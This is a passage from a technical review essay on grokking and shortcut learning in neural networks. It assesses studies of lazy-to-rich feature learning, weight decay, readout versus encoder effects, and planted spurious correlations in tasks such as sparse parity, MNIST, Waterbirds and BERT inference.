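The 2024 kernel study of sparse parity looked for this change directly. A kernel can be split into patterns over the inputs, called eigenfunctions, and a lazy network fits the strongest patterns first. The spurious early features that Sanguino Baustiste and colleagues found are patterns of this kind. In another version of their abstract, they describe the early patterns more cautiously as "not aligned with the predictive input features", and report that the strongest ones become aligned later, when generalisation begins. This fits the lazy-to-rich account, but it shows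 only that the two changes happen at the same time, as with the growth of the winning neurons in the same task.

### Why features keep changing after the fit

A network that already fits its data needs some reason to change its features. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* treats weight decay as a factor that triggers or speeds up the move from the lazy to the rich solution. Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, propose a mechanism. Weight decay keeps the outputs slightly too small, so some error remains even when every training answer is correct. For a two-layer ReLU network without biases, the missing share of a pattern is

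2λ / (Λ + 2λ),

where Λ is the pattern's strength in the kernel and λ the rescaled weight decay. With λ = 0.01, a pattern of strength 1 lacks 2% of its correct size, and one of strength 0.02 lacks half. The leftover error is thus relatively largest where the current features are poorest, and it can strengthen the kernel there.

The theory predicts the same 1/(ηλ) scaling as the delay law, and results on modular addition matched it across an 84 by 90 grid of step sizes and weight decays. But Pracher and colleagues point out that linear models with fixed features also follow this scaling, so the timing alone is not evidence of feature learning. Their calculation also assumes that leftover error strengthens the useful patterns, without deriving this from the network's design. More direct support comes from their observation that the waves needed for modular addition kept emerging in the kernel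 after training accuracy had levelled off.

*Li_2*, another theoretical framework, also begins with a lazy stage, in which the top layer overfits. Hidden neurons then learn features independently and later interact.

### Splitting the network into encoder and readout

Under a strict reading of the lazy-to-rich account, representations should barely improve until test accuracy begins to rise. Chou and colleagues tested this by measuring the representation and the readout separately. They call the part of the network that produces the representation the encoder. They studied both a feedforward network and a transformer on modular addition, permutations and sparse parity, using three random starting points.

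Their main measure, the critical dimension, is lower when a representation separates the answers more robustly. They group the representations by correct answer and project the groups at random onto fewer and fewer dimensions. The critical dimension is roughly the smallest number of dimensions at which a straight boundary can still separate the groups at least half the time.

This measure can distinguish between representations that an ideal readout would classify equally well. For example, suppose two clouds of points have centres at +2 and −2 on the horizontal axis and a horizontal spread of 1. The best vertical boundary classifies 97.7% of points correctly, whatever the vertical spread. If the points are projected onto a line at 45°, accuracy is still 97.7% with a vertical spread of 0.1, but it falls to 58% with a vertical spread of 10, where only a few directions separate the clouds well.

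The critical dimension fell gradually through training in the grokking runs. Across tasks and networks, roughly 5% to 50% of the total fall on test data, and roughly 20% to 80% on training data, came before test accuracy began to rise. Representation learning was therefore slow, but it had already begun by then.

The lower end of the test range is close to what the strict lazy reading predicts. The shares also include improvement from before the network had fitted its training data, so they overstate how much happened during the delay. One of the six averages, for the parity transformer, is weak because that network grokked in only one of its three runs. Most of the grokking runs used an ordinary output scale, so they were not especially lazy to begin with. The result counts against frozen features as a general description of grokking, but it does not refute Kumar and colleagues' demonstration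 that laziness can cause a delay.

Other measurements conflict with the idea of frozen features. Chou and colleagues cite work by Zheng and colleagues in which the kernel changed considerably before test accuracy rose. Howe found that held-out pairs with the same answer began to cluster thousands of epochs before the jump in test accuracy, though the networks were trained with an extra loss that encouraged this clustering. But early progress is not always visible. When Lin and Wang trained networks to decide whether two integers were both even or both odd, restricted loss began to fall only about 50 epochs before test loss, and their measure of feature amplification changed at about the same time as test loss.

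### Is the readout to blame?

Chou and colleagues claim that the readout learns ahead of the encoder and favours the training data. They base this on kernel alignment, which measures how well the similarity of representations across pairs of inputs matches whether the two inputs in each pair have the same answer. When alignment is high, a new readout trained from zero would improve quickly at first. Alignment was much higher on training data than on test data during the delay, and the gap closed as the networks generalised.

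The gap was much smaller in runs without grokking. But some of those runs had far more training data, such as 5,000 parity examples instead of 1,200, which would shrink the gap anyway. The modular-addition transformer is a better comparison because both versions trained on 3,797 pairs.

Memorisation is not confined to the final readout layer. The values in both tables depend only on the representations and the correct answers, not on the readout's weights, so a gap between training and test alignment shows that the encoder itself has arranged the training examples better than the test examples. The larger early fall in critical dimension on the training data also supports this.

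A linear probe, which is a new readout fitted to the frozen representation on the same training examples, tests the network's readout more directly. If the probe does well on test data while the network fails, the problem is in the network's own readout. The separate readout that Kumar and Sankaranarayanan fitted on modular addition was such a probe. It improved on test data before the network did, so for at least part of the delay the representation contained useful features that the network's own readout was not yet using well.

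### Delayed generalisation on handwritten digits

Chou and colleagues reach a different conclusion about the MNIST digits. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) had produced a long delay before generalisation on these digits by training on 1,000 of the 60,000 images and multiplying the starting weights by a constant greater than 1. They call these two choices "nonstandard decisions".

Chou and colleagues repeated the experiment with starting weights six times the usual size. Before test accuracy rose, the accuracy of the linear probe fell and the critical dimension increased. Training was making the representation worse during this period, whereas it slowly improved the representation in the algorithmic tasks. The network's readout also overfitted more than the probe did. With ordinary starting weights and 10,000 images, the delay and these problems disappeared. Chou and colleagues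 conclude that the training setup caused the delay, and they call it spurious grokking.

Their control changed the weights and the amount of data together, so it can't separate the two causes, but earlier results help. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark found no grokking at the standard weight scale, and less of it with more data even when the starting weights were large. Kumar and colleagues removed the MNIST delay by lowering the output scale alone, without changing the weight norm or the data. *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (2025) concludes more generally that grokking is a special case of a badly initialised network in the lazy regime.

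The disagreement is smaller than the word "spurious" suggests. *Omnigrok* calls the enlarged weights "a bit artificial" and explains why digits differ from arithmetic. Raw images are already a fairly good representation, so a network can do well without learning much better features, whereas in arithmetic a network with a poor representation can only guess. *Omnigrok* also induced delays in classifying film reviews and predicting properties of molecules, again with enlarged starting weights and little data. These examples show that a delay can be produced outside arithmetic, but they are poor evidence that ordinary training on such data includes a long memorising phase.

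In *Grokking Explained*, Carvalho, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2025) argue that small samples also matter because they can contain too few examples of some subtypes, so that the training data differ in composition from the test data. They produced delays in artificial data by making some subtypes rare, even when examples were plentiful, and prevented them by removing those subtypes completely. They also report supporting experiments on MNIST, in which they grouped each digit into subtypes and changed the proportions. If they are right, enlarging the weights is not the only way to produce delayed generalisation on digits. However, learning from deliberately mismatched training and test data is a different problem from filling in a randomly divided addition table.

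### One takeover, two descriptions

In the parity network, the hidden neurons' outputs are the representation and the output weights are the readout. The sparse takeover could therefore come from a delayed change in the readout. A few neurons might gradually come to respond to the three relevant inputs, and the output layer might start to use them only later.

Merrill and colleagues' measurements only partly fit this. They ranked neurons by their incoming weights, which belong to the encoder, and those weights grew just before the transition, so the encoder changed as well. In a ReLU network, gradient descent tends to make a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights grow together, so it is hard to tell from size alone which led.

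The critical dimension has the opposite weakness, because it can fall when useful neurons merely grow. In the two-cloud example, the horizontal axis could be the output of a useful neuron and the vertical axis, with its spread of 10, the output of a useless one. If the useful neuron's output becomes five times as large, accuracy along the 45° line rises from 58% to 81%. The neuron still carries the same information, so no new feature has formed. If a few growing neurons came to dominate the network, the critical dimension could therefore fall as if the representation had improved, and the two research groups may partly have measured the same event.

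The accounts are compatible if features form slowly and weight decay then removes whatever the finished solution does not need. The representation would improve gradually, while the number of active neurons would fall suddenly. Chou and colleagues object that sparsification accompanies grokking without explaining why generalisation is late, but slow feature learning could explain the delay.

Unlike the sparse-circuit explanation, the feature explanation allows a network to generalise while still using most of its neurons, as Sager and colleagues' networks did on modular addition. If a working sparse circuit already exists during the delay, removing the memorising neurons should raise test accuracy at once. If the features are still poor, removing those neurons should not have this effect, but improving the features should shorten the delay even if the neurons remain, as rotating the embeddings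 towards the right subspace did on permutations. *How to Tame Grokking* (2026) also found that directly changing the geometry of a network's representations substantially altered the delay across several tasks and architectures, although the mechanism behind this effect is still unknown.

### A joint measurement

Sparse parity is the best task for separating the explanations, because the final circuit has only six to eight neurons. Researchers could train a network to the end, identify those neurons, and return to copies saved during the delay. They could then measure each copy's accuracy on new strings in three ways.

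| Test on a copy from the delay | Memorising neurons outweigh a working circuit | Readout lags behind good features | Good features are still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final neurons with the existing readout | succeeds | fails | fails |
| Final neurons with a new readout | succeeds | succeeds | fails |
| All neurons with a new readout | probably succeeds | succeeds | fails |

If only the last test succeeded, that would mean useful features first formed across other neurons and later moved into the final ones. Neither account clearly predicts this. Random groups of six to eight neurons would serve as a control. Scaling every neuron's output to the same average size before calculating the critical dimension would distinguish better features from larger ones.

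Merrill and colleagues came close to running the first test. They compared the final neurons' outputs with those of the full network. Before the transition, however, the full network was right only about half the time, so low agreement with it does not show that the final neurons were wrong. Chou and colleagues trained a parity network of the same width, with the same loss and weight decay, and measured its representation but not its active neurons. Both sets of measurements could be made on the same runs with existing methods.

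## Experiments with planted shortcuts

A shortcut is a simple feature that gives the right answer for many training examples at once, whereas a memorised answer applies to only one. Researchers plant a shortcut by building training data where the feature usually agrees with the correct answer, then test the network on data where it does not. If the early phase of grokking resembles reliance on a shortcut, these experiments should help explain when and why a network stops using it.

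### Shared features and stored examples

*Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) gives the usual definition, in which a feature is core if its relation to the label is the same in training and test data, and spurious if that relation changes. For the cow classifier described earlier, the animal's shape is a core feature and the grass is a spurious one.

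Planted shortcuts and memorisation can affect training in similar ways. A network may learn either one early and use it to lower its training loss, which leaves less loss to remove by learning the intended rule. Both also fail on inputs where the rule still holds.

Shortcuts differ from memorisation in the training errors they leave. Suppose a shortcut gives the right answer for 90% of 10,000 training examples. A network that follows it needs only one feature but gets 1,000 examples wrong, and these errors can push it towards the rule. A network that memorises has to store 10,000 answers and gets them all right, so something else, such as weight decay, has to drive any later change. If the network with the shortcut later learns the rule, this is not grokking in the strict sense, because the network had not yet fitted its training data.

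A network can also follow the shortcut and memorise the exceptions. Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, simulated this with a spurious feature that agreed with the label in 90% of training examples and was easier to learn than the core feature. When the inputs contained only these two features, the model first followed the spurious feature, then switched to the core feature to correct its remaining errors. When each input also contained its own random noise, the model used the noise to memorise the exceptions and never switched.

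They also prove a version of this for a linear classifier with very weak weight decay. With enough noise dimensions and a strong enough spurious feature, the classifier gets every training example right but follows the spurious feature on new inputs. Memorisation removes the errors that would otherwise make the model abandon the shortcut, but is not itself the shortcut here.

### When a stronger shortcut helps

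*When Data Imbalance Helps* (Chou and Hoang, July 2026) reports a task on which balanced data gave some of the worst results, even though balancing the data until the spurious feature carries no information is a common remedy for shortcuts. Small transformers received five numbers between 0 and 19 and had to decide whether their sum was odd or even. The shortcut was to use the parity of the largest number. For 3, 8, 14, 6 and 2, the sum is 33 and the largest number is 14, so the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Replacing the 3 with a 4 makes the sum even, so the shortcut gives the right answer.

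Chou and Hoang trained networks on 16,384 sequences and varied the share for which the shortcut gave the right answer. They tested the networks on 2,048 sequences for which the shortcut was always wrong, so a network that followed it scored 0%, compared with 50% for guessing. They ran this test every 100 epochs for 15,000 epochs and counted a run as having learned the rule if it ever scored 100%. The table gives the share of 30 runs that learned the rule. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer layer that move information between positions in the input.

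| Network | Shortcut right in 50% | Shortcut right in 70% | Shortcut right in 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one head | 33% | 7% | 0% |
| One layer, two heads | 10% | 10% | 3% |
| Two layers, one head | 10% | 27% | 53% |
| Two layers, two heads | 0% | 43% | 77% |

Two-layer networks also benefited when the shortcut was the parity of the first number. A shortcut can help even when it is usually wrong. In another task, networks had to find the remainder after dividing the sum by 3, and the shortcut was the remainder of the first number. A random shortcut would be right a third of the time, and when the shortcut was right that often, none of the networks with two layers and two heads learned the rule. But 93% learned it when the shortcut was right only 15% of the time, and 90% did when it was right half the time.

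The effect of depth is less consistent. With remainders modulo 3 and the largest number as the shortcut, a network with one layer and one head had the best result, 50%. Some solutions were also unstable. With four times the weight decay, 21 of 30 two-layer, two-head networks reached 100% at the 90% setting, but 15 of them later fell back almost to following the shortcut.

### The saturation explanation

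Chou and Hoang propose that the shortcut helps by becoming saturated. An example that a network answers correctly and confidently produces almost no gradient. Once the shortcut has solved most of the training set, the remaining gradient comes largely from the exceptions, which can then reorganise a network with enough capacity. With balanced data, no strong shortcut forms, so neither group of examples dominates. They suggest that in a one-layer network, the rule and the shortcut have to compete for the same weights.

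To test this, they compared the gradient on sequences where the shortcut fails with the gradient on sequences where it works. At the 90% setting, the gradient where the shortcut fails was 8.8 times as large in networks with one layer and one head, and 16.8 times as large in networks with two layers and two heads.

At the 90% setting, however, a ratio of about 9 is what a network that has learned only the shortcut would produce. Such a network minimises its loss by giving the shortcut's answer a probability of 0.9, so its error is 0.1 on each of the nine examples where the shortcut works and 0.9 on the tenth. The exception's gradient is nine times as large, but exceptions are outnumbered nine to one, so the two groups' effects on the shortcut cancel. The one-layer networks were close to this balance at both imbalanced settings, with ratios of 2.4 at 70% (where balance requires 2.3) and 8.8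 at 90%. Their two gradients also pointed in almost opposite directions.

The higher ratio in two-layer networks is harder to interpret. Chou and Hoang measured it at the end of training, when most runs had already learned the rule, and it varied widely between runs. They also calculated it on held-out sequences. A network that has memorised the exceptions in its training set can still have a large gradient on new exceptions, although that gradient no longer drives training.

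The attention heads provide better evidence that a shortcut circuit forms and later loses influence. Chou and Hoang measured the rank correlation between a head's preference for each position and the size of the number there. At the 90% setting, this correlation peaked at about 0.98 in both the smallest networks, which had one layer and one head, and the largest, which had two of each. It ended at 0.97 in the smallest networks, which never learned the rule, but fell to 0.68 in the largest. Among the largest networks, successful runs finished with 22% of their attention on the largest number, compared with 62% for unsuccessful runs.

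They also looked for heads that helped both when the shortcut worked and when it failed, and whose activations were useful in either case. In two-layer networks at the 90% setting, the first such head appeared at epoch 960 on average with two heads per layer, and at epoch 3,226 with one. By the time a two-layer network reached 100%, nearly all its heads met a slightly looser version of this test. With so few heads, this is little evidence about sparsity, but it does not look like a large circuit being replaced by a small one.

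Chou and Hoang state that these analyses are correlational and leave direct causal tests to future work. For example, they did not force a head to stop attending to the largest number and check whether the network then learned the rule. Useful heads were also not sufficient for learning the rule. With balanced data, 23 of the 30 two-layer, two-head networks formed at least one useful head, but none learned the rule.

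### A shortcut that teaches part of the rule

Another explanation is that the shortcut teaches the network something it also needs for the rule. The network has to learn which numbers are odd both to use the parity of the largest number and to find the parity of a sum. Chou and Hoang's measurements fit this explanation. They calculated how well the information a head passes on separates odd from even numbers, on a scale with a maximum of 0.867. In two-layer, two-head networks at the 90% setting, this score was already 0.80 when the shortcut was strongest, compared with 0.29 with balanced data, and it rose only to 0.86 by the time the networks had learned the rule.

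This would also explain why a shortcut that is usually wrong can help with remainders modulo 3, since a network has to recognise the remainders to use the shortcut. In So and colleagues' experiments with cellular automata, misleading clues helped a network learn a rule, perhaps for a similar reason. Recognising odd numbers was not enough by itself, because one-layer networks also learned to do this fairly well. Testing a shortcut that shares nothing with the rule, such as an extra symbol that usually gives the answer, would distinguish this explanation from saturation.

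Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, planted a shortcut that shares no inputs with the rule. In one of their tasks, a form of sparse parity, the rule set the label to the product of ten inputs, and the shortcut was the product of four others. The network had one hidden layer of 100 neurons and trained on fresh examples throughout, so it had no fixed training set to memorise. It learned the rule more slowly when the shortcut was stronger.

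Their theory gives a reason. Let λ be the share of examples on which the shortcut is right, and suppose the network has learned to trust it with probability λ. A share λ of the examples then has an error of 1 − λ, and a share 1 − λ has an error of λ. Both groups push the network towards the rule, with a total strength of 2λ(1 − λ). Without a shortcut, every example has an error of ½, so the total is ½. The shortcut therefore multiplies the push by

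4λ(1 − λ),

which is 0.36 for λ = 0.9 and 0.04 for λ = 0.99. The larger errors on the exceptions don't make up for the smaller errors on everything else. If the same calculation holds for Chou and Hoang's transformers, saturation alone should slow learning, so their result needs a further cause, such as a shared feature.

### One law for grokking and shortcuts

Truong and Truong (March 2026) make the strongest claim for the analogy in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*. They treat grokking and shortcut learning as one process, in which weight decay slowly moves a network from a solution with a high weight norm to one with a lower norm. They extend the delay law for modular arithmetic to shortcuts and predict that the delay is again proportional to 1/λ, where λ is now weight decay strength. They expect weak decay to leave the shortcut in place, intermediate decay to produce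 a delayed change, and strong decay to prevent learning.

Truong and Truong's main test used CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes. They gave each class a border colour, put the matching colour on 95% of the training images, and tested the networks on images without borders. They also used two datasets with natural or composite cues. In CelebA, the task was to recognise whether a person was smiling, and the spurious feature was hair colour. In Waterbirds, which consists of bird pictures pasted onto backgrounds, the task was to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and 95% of the training birds had the matching background. For these two datasets, the table below and the text report worst-group accuracy, which is the network's lowest accuracy on any combination of label and spurious feature.

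| Test | Weak decay | Intermediate decay | Strong decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 without borders, small network | 58–69% | 55–58% | 26–44% |
| CIFAR-10 without borders, ResNet-18 without normalisation | 60.0% | 69.8% | 49.5% |
| CIFAR-10 without borders, ResNet-18 with batch normalisation | 73.9% | 78.1% | 74.7% |
| CelebA, worst group | 89.1% | 88.0% | 87.0% |

The theory implies that intermediate decay should work best. It did for ResNet-18, a larger image network, but the small network used for the main test did best with weak decay. The caption to that experiment's graph places the best accuracy in the intermediate range, which contradicts the figures in the text. The theory also predicts that the delay should rise in proportion to 1/λ, but the reported correlation was −0.43.

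Worst-group accuracy did not improve with stronger decay on either of the other datasets. It fell slightly on CelebA and stayed between 7% and 9% on Waterbirds at every strength. The Waterbirds result is a weak test of the theory, because the small network may not have learned much about birds. Other researchers got 64% from ordinary training with a ResNet-50 pretrained on a large image collection.

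Truong and Truong attribute these failures to a lack of "clean norm separation", meaning that the total norm does not track the change from shortcut to real feature closely enough. They use this to explain why the delay law failed on CIFAR-10, but their summary table lists clean norm separation as confirmed there. For modular arithmetic, they report that all six predictions held, but leave the full details to separate work.

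The theory starts from two solutions that both fit the training data perfectly. In Truong and Truong's CIFAR-10 experiments, a network using only the border colour can do this only if the colour predicts the label of every training image. When they tested that case, accuracy on images without borders was 10.2%, about chance. Weight decay therefore did not move the network away from the shortcut in the one case that matched the theory's starting point. When the border colour is right for only 95% of training images, the images it misclassifies can themselves push the network towards real features, so a later improvement need not come from weight decay.

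They are also inconsistent about which solution has the higher norm. Their definition says the shortcut does, and the delay formula depends on this, because weight decay would otherwise keep the network at the shortcut. But to explain why networks find the shortcut first, they argue that it has the lower norm and is therefore closer to the small starting weights. They also give it the lower norm when they discuss language models. In Bayat and colleagues' linear model, training with weak weight decay selects the classifier that follows the shortcut, so a shortcut need not have the higher norm.

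### Few strong directions or many weak ones

The two processes are hard to treat as one, mainly because their solutions seem to have opposite structures. Truong and Truong argue that a shortcut depends on large weights in a few directions, such as those that detect a border colour, while real features are spread over many smaller weights. The parity experiment, by contrast, suggested that the memorising subnetwork is dense and the generalising one is sparse.

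Weight decay can favour a solution that spreads its weights over many features. Suppose a network needs a score of 4 and each useful feature has the value 1. A single weight of 4 has a squared norm of 16, whereas sixteen weights of 0.25 produce the same score with a squared norm of 1. If a shortcut relies on few features and the real solution on many, weight decay should make a network use more components as it gives up the shortcut, but the parity network came to use fewer.

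Both changes could lower the norm, because efficiency also depends on how many examples each component is used for. But a law based only on total norm can't predict whether a network will become sparser or denser when it generalises, and the dense-to-sparse account depends on which of these happens.

In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) tested the dense-to-sparse account on a shortcut that occurs naturally in language data. They trained BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. When two sentences share most of their words, one often follows from the other, but "The president advised the doctor" does not follow from "The doctor advised the president". BERT's accuracy on ordinary test pairs levelled off early, and its accuracy on misleading pairs like this one began to rise much later.

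At several points in training, the researchers searched for the smallest subnetwork whose accuracy was within three percentage points of the full model's. On misleading pairs, this subnetwork grew sharply as the model generalised. The model had built its better solution on top of the shortcut. Nine attention heads appeared in all the subnetworks, including those that did not generalise, and four of these heads linked words that occurred in both sentences. Removing three of the nine lowered accuracy from 83.3% to 80.4% on ordinary pairs and from 86.7% to 3.6% on pairs with subject and object swapped.

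The growth in subnetwork size is not directly comparable with the parity result, because the two studies used different criteria. Bhaskar and colleagues required a subnetwork to match only the full model's accuracy, so before generalisation a very small one could do so by failing on the same kind of sentence. Merrill and colleagues required it to reproduce every prediction. The shared heads are stronger evidence than this growth against competing subnetworks in BERT, because removing them damages the generalising solution.

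Qiu and colleagues' smaller networks formed separate groups of neurons for the shortcut and the rule, consistent with a competition account. But when the shortcut was strong, its neurons kept their weights after the network had learned the rule, and the rule's neurons came to outweigh them. The network gradually forgot a weak shortcut, which was right in about 60% of examples. A network can therefore learn the rule without abandoning a strong shortcut.

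### Where networks store the exceptions

*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) looked for the neurons that memorise the exceptions to a shortcut. It used the pretrained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, where the exceptions, or minority groups, are landbirds on water and waterbirds on land. It ranked the network's channels, which are groups of neurons that detect the same pattern across an image, by the size of their weights or gradients. It then set the top one, two or three channels to zero.

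This changed training accuracy by up to 11.96 percentage points on the minority groups, but by no more than 2.15 on the majority groups. Test accuracy on the minority groups changed much less. In one comparison, removing three channels changed training accuracy on images of waterbirds on land by 10.72 points and test accuracy by 0.31. You et al. conclude that a small set of channels memorises the minority examples, while the whole network stores the majority ones. Maini et al. had likewise found that memorised wrong labels depend on very few neurons.

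This is again the reverse of dense memorisation, but the evidence has limits. Before You and colleagues removed anything, the network classified only 47.8% of the landbirds on water and 69.6% of the waterbirds on land in its training set correctly, so it had not memorised many of the exceptions. It may have classified the exceptions it did get right by narrow margins, in which case removing any important channel would change more of their predictions than those of the majority. The effect on test images was much smaller, which makes narrow margins less likely to be the whole explanation. A few channels can also have a large effect on memorised examples even if many others help to store them.

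They also trained the network to produce similar features with and without its most prominent channels, choosing 0.01% of them each time. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 64.0% to 80.9%. Discouraging dependence on a few channels can therefore accompany better generalisation, but the training also differed in other ways. Replacing one part of the new loss with the usual classification loss reduced the gain from 16.9 points to 7.3, so the improvement doesn't measure how much harm the memorising channels had done.
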